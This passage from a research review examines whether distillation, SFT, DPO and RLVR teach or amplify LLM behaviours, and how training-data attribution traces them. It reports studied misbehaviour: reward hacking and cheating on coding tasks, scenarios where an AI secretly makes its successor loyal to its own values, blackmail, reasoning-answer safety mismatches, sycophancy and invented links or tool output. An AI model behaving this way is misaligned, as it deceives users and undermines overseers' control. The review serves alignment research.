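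Only one of the two trained models writes a long chain of thought before answering, which may explain part of the difference.

In the same paper, Ren and colleagues ran what may be the cleanest comparison of the two methods. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using the same pool of questions, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates as in SFT. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information, the base model scored 54.7 percent and the distilled model 72.8. Two versions of the GRPO model, with slightly different rewards for formatting, scored 67.5 and 70.9. As in the 32B result, the distilled model did somewhat better on facts.

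They published no safety score for the GRPO models. Running the same harmful requests on those models would allow a direct comparison. The distilled model was again much better at mathematics, scoring 66.0 percent on AIME24 against at most 19.7 percent for the GRPO models, so even if the GRPO models complied with fewer of these requests, the reason could be weaker training.

### Few matched tests of other misbehavior

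No published study appears to have distilled one copy of a base model, trained another copy by reinforcement learning, and compared the two for deception, sycophancy or reward hacking. Each available study lacks part of this design.

*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) tested a model for sycophancy before and after distillation. The model's score for resisting sycophancy rose slightly, from 89.7 to 92.7 percent, while its accuracy on three sets of factual questions fell. The paper had no version trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

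*Reward Hacking Benchmark* has the closest comparison for reward hacking, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but V3 isn't a distilled reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a student model can copy cheating from its teacher, so distillation can also lead to reward hacking.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for models whose reasoning and final answer differ in safety. Two R1-Distill models showed a clear mismatch on ordinary harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. These models differ in their bases, sizes and safety training, so the result can't be attributed to distillation or reinforcement learning. Such a mismatch also doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone.

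Future comparisons will need to control for how much each model reasons. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning increased the effect. If a distilled model writes longer chains of thought than one trained by reinforcement learning, it could look more honest solely because of that extra length.

The OLMo 3 7B models provide most of what is needed to compare distillation with reinforcement learning, because the distilled Think-SFT and the RL-Zero models share a base model. Think-SFT had a lower unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench than any RL-Zero model, but only Think-SFT was trained on safety examples. Sycophancy would be a better first test, because neither kind of model was trained specifically to disagree with a user who is wrong.

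## Is a behavior learned at the stage where it first shows?

A stage effect marks when a behavior becomes common, which can be later than when the model learned it. In Countdown-Code, cheating rose from almost zero to 96 percent during RLVR, but only if the SFT data had contained a few cheats. To find out which stage taught a behavior, researchers have to change the training data and check whether the behavior still appears. Several groups did this in 2026, one of them starting with pretraining.

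### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it later behaves. They compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data differed only in the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles and stories, about 1 percent of the data, which showed an AI behaving badly for one model and well for the other when the stakes are high.

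The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Situations in the documents (%) | Other situations (%) |
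|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, based on the data and method of OLMo 3 Instruct. With a system prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The gap between them fell from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 afterward, so roughly 70 percent of it remained. That figure is only an estimate because the base models were tested without the system prompt.

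The same post-training had opposite effects on different base models. It lowered the rate in the model trained on ordinary text but slightly raised it in the one whose training included stories of well-behaved AI, to 13.2 percent in one comparison. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to OLMo 3's safety data, which cover misuse such as toxic requests but not the deception and power-seeking in their test. The model whose training included stories of badly behaved AI had a higher rate than the ordinary-text model before post-training and a lower rate afterward. Early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in later training.

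A model trained on stories of well-behaved AI only in a final phase of one billion tokens, just before SFT, had a rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, close to the 13.2 percent for the model that had them throughout. A short phase before SFT can therefore have effects that last through both SFT and DPO.

The study has clear limits. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, used questions with two fixed answers and left out RLVR.

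### Does the difference survive reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, added the missing stage. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

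On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents:

- On five of seven chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same. The version with well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with badly behaved AI did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs.
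- On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly.

Both versions trained on documents did at least as well on the chat tests as the version trained without them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AI in the story behaves. Scores on every chat test except blackmail also improved during RLVR, and RLVR had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

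These results make it less likely that the stories shaped behavior broadly. They don't show that RLVR erased the effect, because OpenAI also used a different model, less synthetic text and no safety data. Applying RLVR to Tice and colleagues' public models would isolate its effect.

### RLVR and answers the model could already give

RLVR can make a behavior common without teaching it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for this in Tülu 3.1 8B, a later version of Tülu 3, using competition mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

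$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}
$$

averaged over the problems. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each. If five of the 512 are correct, pass@16 is about 15 percent and pass@256 is about 97 percent, so a large $k$ detects abilities that a model rarely uses.

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. The DPO checkpoint could already solve more of the problems, though only occasionally. RLVR made some of those correct answers much more likely and others rarer. This result comes from one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show that RLVR never teaches anything new.

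Li and colleagues also found a narrowing inside the model. They calculated the effective rank of its activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in use:

$$
\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)
$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$. Two directions with equal shares give 2, and shares of 90 and 10 percent give about 1.4. The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. It doesn't directly measure the variety of a model's answers, though. In OLMo 3 Think, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed most of that variety.

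RLVR also had little effect in a test of the values that OLMo 3 7B Instruct expresses. *Where do LLM values come from* ranks 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favored them at each stage. The ranking changed most during Instruct's SFT and DPO, and least during RLVR. RLVR's rewards were not all verifiable, since a judge model scored the answers to general chat prompts. This weakens the post's suggestion that the ranking changed least during RLVR because all the rewards were verifiable.

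Repeated sampling could also show whether RLVR teaches misbehavior. If a few of 500 answers from the DPO checkpoint already show the behavior, RLVR may only have made it more frequent.

### Accidental patterns in SFT data

If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may reply that he didn't. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced this error to about 250 SFT examples that correctly reject false claims worded the same way, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to associate the wording with rejection. Retraining it with fewer of these examples, or adding some that accept true claims, made it reject true claims less often.

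They found such causes with a tool that compares an odd response with the training data. A language model first lists ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the SFT set. The tool then finds the 1,000 response features most similar to the odd behavior and counts the prompt features that occur with them. For instance, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a question uses formal language. Formal, elaborate wording accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 percent of them in a single coding dataset.

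Murray and colleagues followed three of these patterns through the checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B: very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, code without an introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function", and a particular type of mathematical solution when a question had a long framing. They measured how much more often each behavior occurred when the prompt contained its trigger. DPO and RLVR strengthened these patterns in some cases and weakened them in others, but did not eliminate them. Murray and colleagues found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

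Tülu 3 kept one harmful habit even though RLVR trained it on mathematics. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23 percent of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the others. Most responses in that dataset use sympy, a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other questions made the final model use sympy 50 percent more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output. RLVR may have left this habit in place because a made-up result that happens to be right still earns the full reward.

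The retraining experiments show that SFT taught the false rejections. They don't include full reinforcement learning runs, so they can't show how much changing the SFT data would alter the final model. Murray and colleagues suggest that the features the preference pairs favor might help predict what happens during DPO.

### Ranking training examples by their contribution

Training data attribution ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a behavior. The classical method, influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if one example had more or less weight in training. This takes a lot of compute for large models. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that probes, which detect a concept in a model's activations, can approximate a version of this method more than ten times faster.

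In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to explain a change in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. The SFT checkpoint refuses certain harmful requests that come with a formatting instruction, such as a request to write a false message about a competitor in at most 50 words, but the DPO checkpoint often complies. Both checkpoints refuse the same requests without the formatting instruction.

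The researchers first gave both checkpoints 150 such requests. Let $h(x,y)$ be the SFT checkpoint's average activations over response $y$ to prompt $x$. The direction of the behavior change is

$$
v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\left[h(x_j, y_j^{\text{DPO}}) - h(x_j, y_j^{\text{SFT}})\right]
$$

For each preference pair $i$, with chosen response $y_{c,i}$ and rejected response $y_{r,i}$, they calculated

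$$
d_i = h(x_i, y_{c,i}) - h(x_i, y_{r,i})
$$

and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $v$ and $d_i$. A pair ranks high if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the DPO checkpoint's responses differ from the SFT checkpoint's. The top pairs were mostly requests for explicit or insulting content, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

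To test the ranking, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the roughly 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63 |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78 |
| Remove data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84 |

Filtering did not hurt the model's scores in mathematics, instruction following or a test of excessive refusal, but swapping the labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. Rankings from a judge model and a gradient-based method worked less well at 30,000 pairs, although both did better when the researchers removed only a few. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

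The retraining makes this convincing, because a ranking always has a top example, even when no single example matters much. *Where do LLM values come from* shows this problem in an OLMo 3 7B model that learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis. The same ranking method put a preference pair that favored compliance at the top and one that favored refusal at the bottom, but it couldn't explain why the first kind had more effect than the second.

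### Predicting what DPO will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of OLMo 3's preference data before training on that data. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data, then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, each active on only some texts. People can often interpret these features as concepts, such as refusal or religion.

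The researchers grouped related features and, separately, sorted the preference pairs into clusters with similar content. Let $u_{i,m}$ measure how much more the features in group $m$ appear in the chosen response of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. The prediction for cluster $B_k$ is

$$
\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for } i \in B_k \;-\; \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for } i \notin B_k
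$$

A positive value means the pairs favor the concept more in this cluster than elsewhere, so DPO should strengthen it there. Comparing with other pairs removes general differences, such as chosen responses being longer.

The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how features changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which predicted changes for particular types of prompts, was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), probably because many of these types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions on prompts from the preference set, so accuracy could be lower on other prompts.

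The analysis also found preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. All four models tested, including OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. These pairs offer a more direct explanation for Instruct's loss of resistance to jailbreaks than the general difference between the two Qwen teachers, though both could contribute. Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the loss to the pairs.

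To prevent the loss, Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward that DPO uses:

$$
r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)
$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign strengthens a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. This worked fairly consistently across the four models and kept much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks. Removing data can only take away a lesson, while this correction can also push refusals above the SFT checkpoint's level.

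Narrower behaviors were harder to fix. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a model that, after DPO, praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics and gave more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. It also more readily wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best corrections reduced these behaviors on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

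A behavior can increase at a different stage from the one that taught it, as the fan fiction example shows. Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched a text search for fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. SFT had probably taught the behavior, and the remaining preference pairs then amplified it. Repeating SFT without those stories would test this.

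General sycophancy was similar. The SFT checkpoint already scored high, and the researchers found few clearly sycophantic preference pairs outside physics. Correcting the reward only brought sycophancy back to about the SFT level, and a stronger correction hurt general ability. Yang and colleagues also point to SFT, since in each of their three model families, the four datasets with the strongest signs of sycophancy were all SFT sets. Blank and colleagues' failed filtering attempts differ because the behavior they measured clearly rose at DPO.

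### When removing examples changes nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested attribution on OLMo 3's SFT stage. To save compute, they trained small add-on weights for the 7B base model on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of Think's SFT set. They studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning politically liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

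For each behavior, the researchers ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained the model again. Refusal was the only behavior for which this clearly worked better than removing random examples. Removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid, even though fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Deleting all bold formatting from the training examples didn't reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

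The ranking methods could find harmful examples when a known source caused the behavior. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. After training on this mix, the model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked highest reduced this rate to zero, and using a probe's ranking instead reduced it to 2.7 percent. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced it only to 13.9 percent.

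When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding examples, most of the behaviors still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Adding back the examples ranked highest for refusal restored it. This helps explain the difference, because refusal depended on a limited set of examples, while almost any assistant-like data could bring out the other behaviors.

The researchers distinguish behaviors that SFT teaches from those it elicits, which the base model already had as part of an assistant's character. To separate the two, they cut off Think-SFT's responses just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue them. For most behaviors, the base model continued in much the same way as Think-SFT did. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which suggests that SFT taught both. But filtering still failed to remove the validation of feelings, so a behavior can be new at a stage without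 depending on a few identifiable examples.

A behavior can also be hard to remove when many examples each contribute a little. *Where do LLM values come from* found that estimates from 1 percent of a dataset predicted changes in values about as well as estimates from all of it. If any small sample carries the same signal, deleting the highest-ranked examples leaves most of that signal in place.

Rosser and Lee's small training run limits these conclusions. Their model gave usable assistant answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's released Think-SFT, so some behaviors may have had little chance to develop. When they repeated two of the filtering tests starting from the model before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. This fits the idea that midtraining, which included Tülu 3's instruction data, had already taught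 part of the behavior that seemed to begin at SFT.
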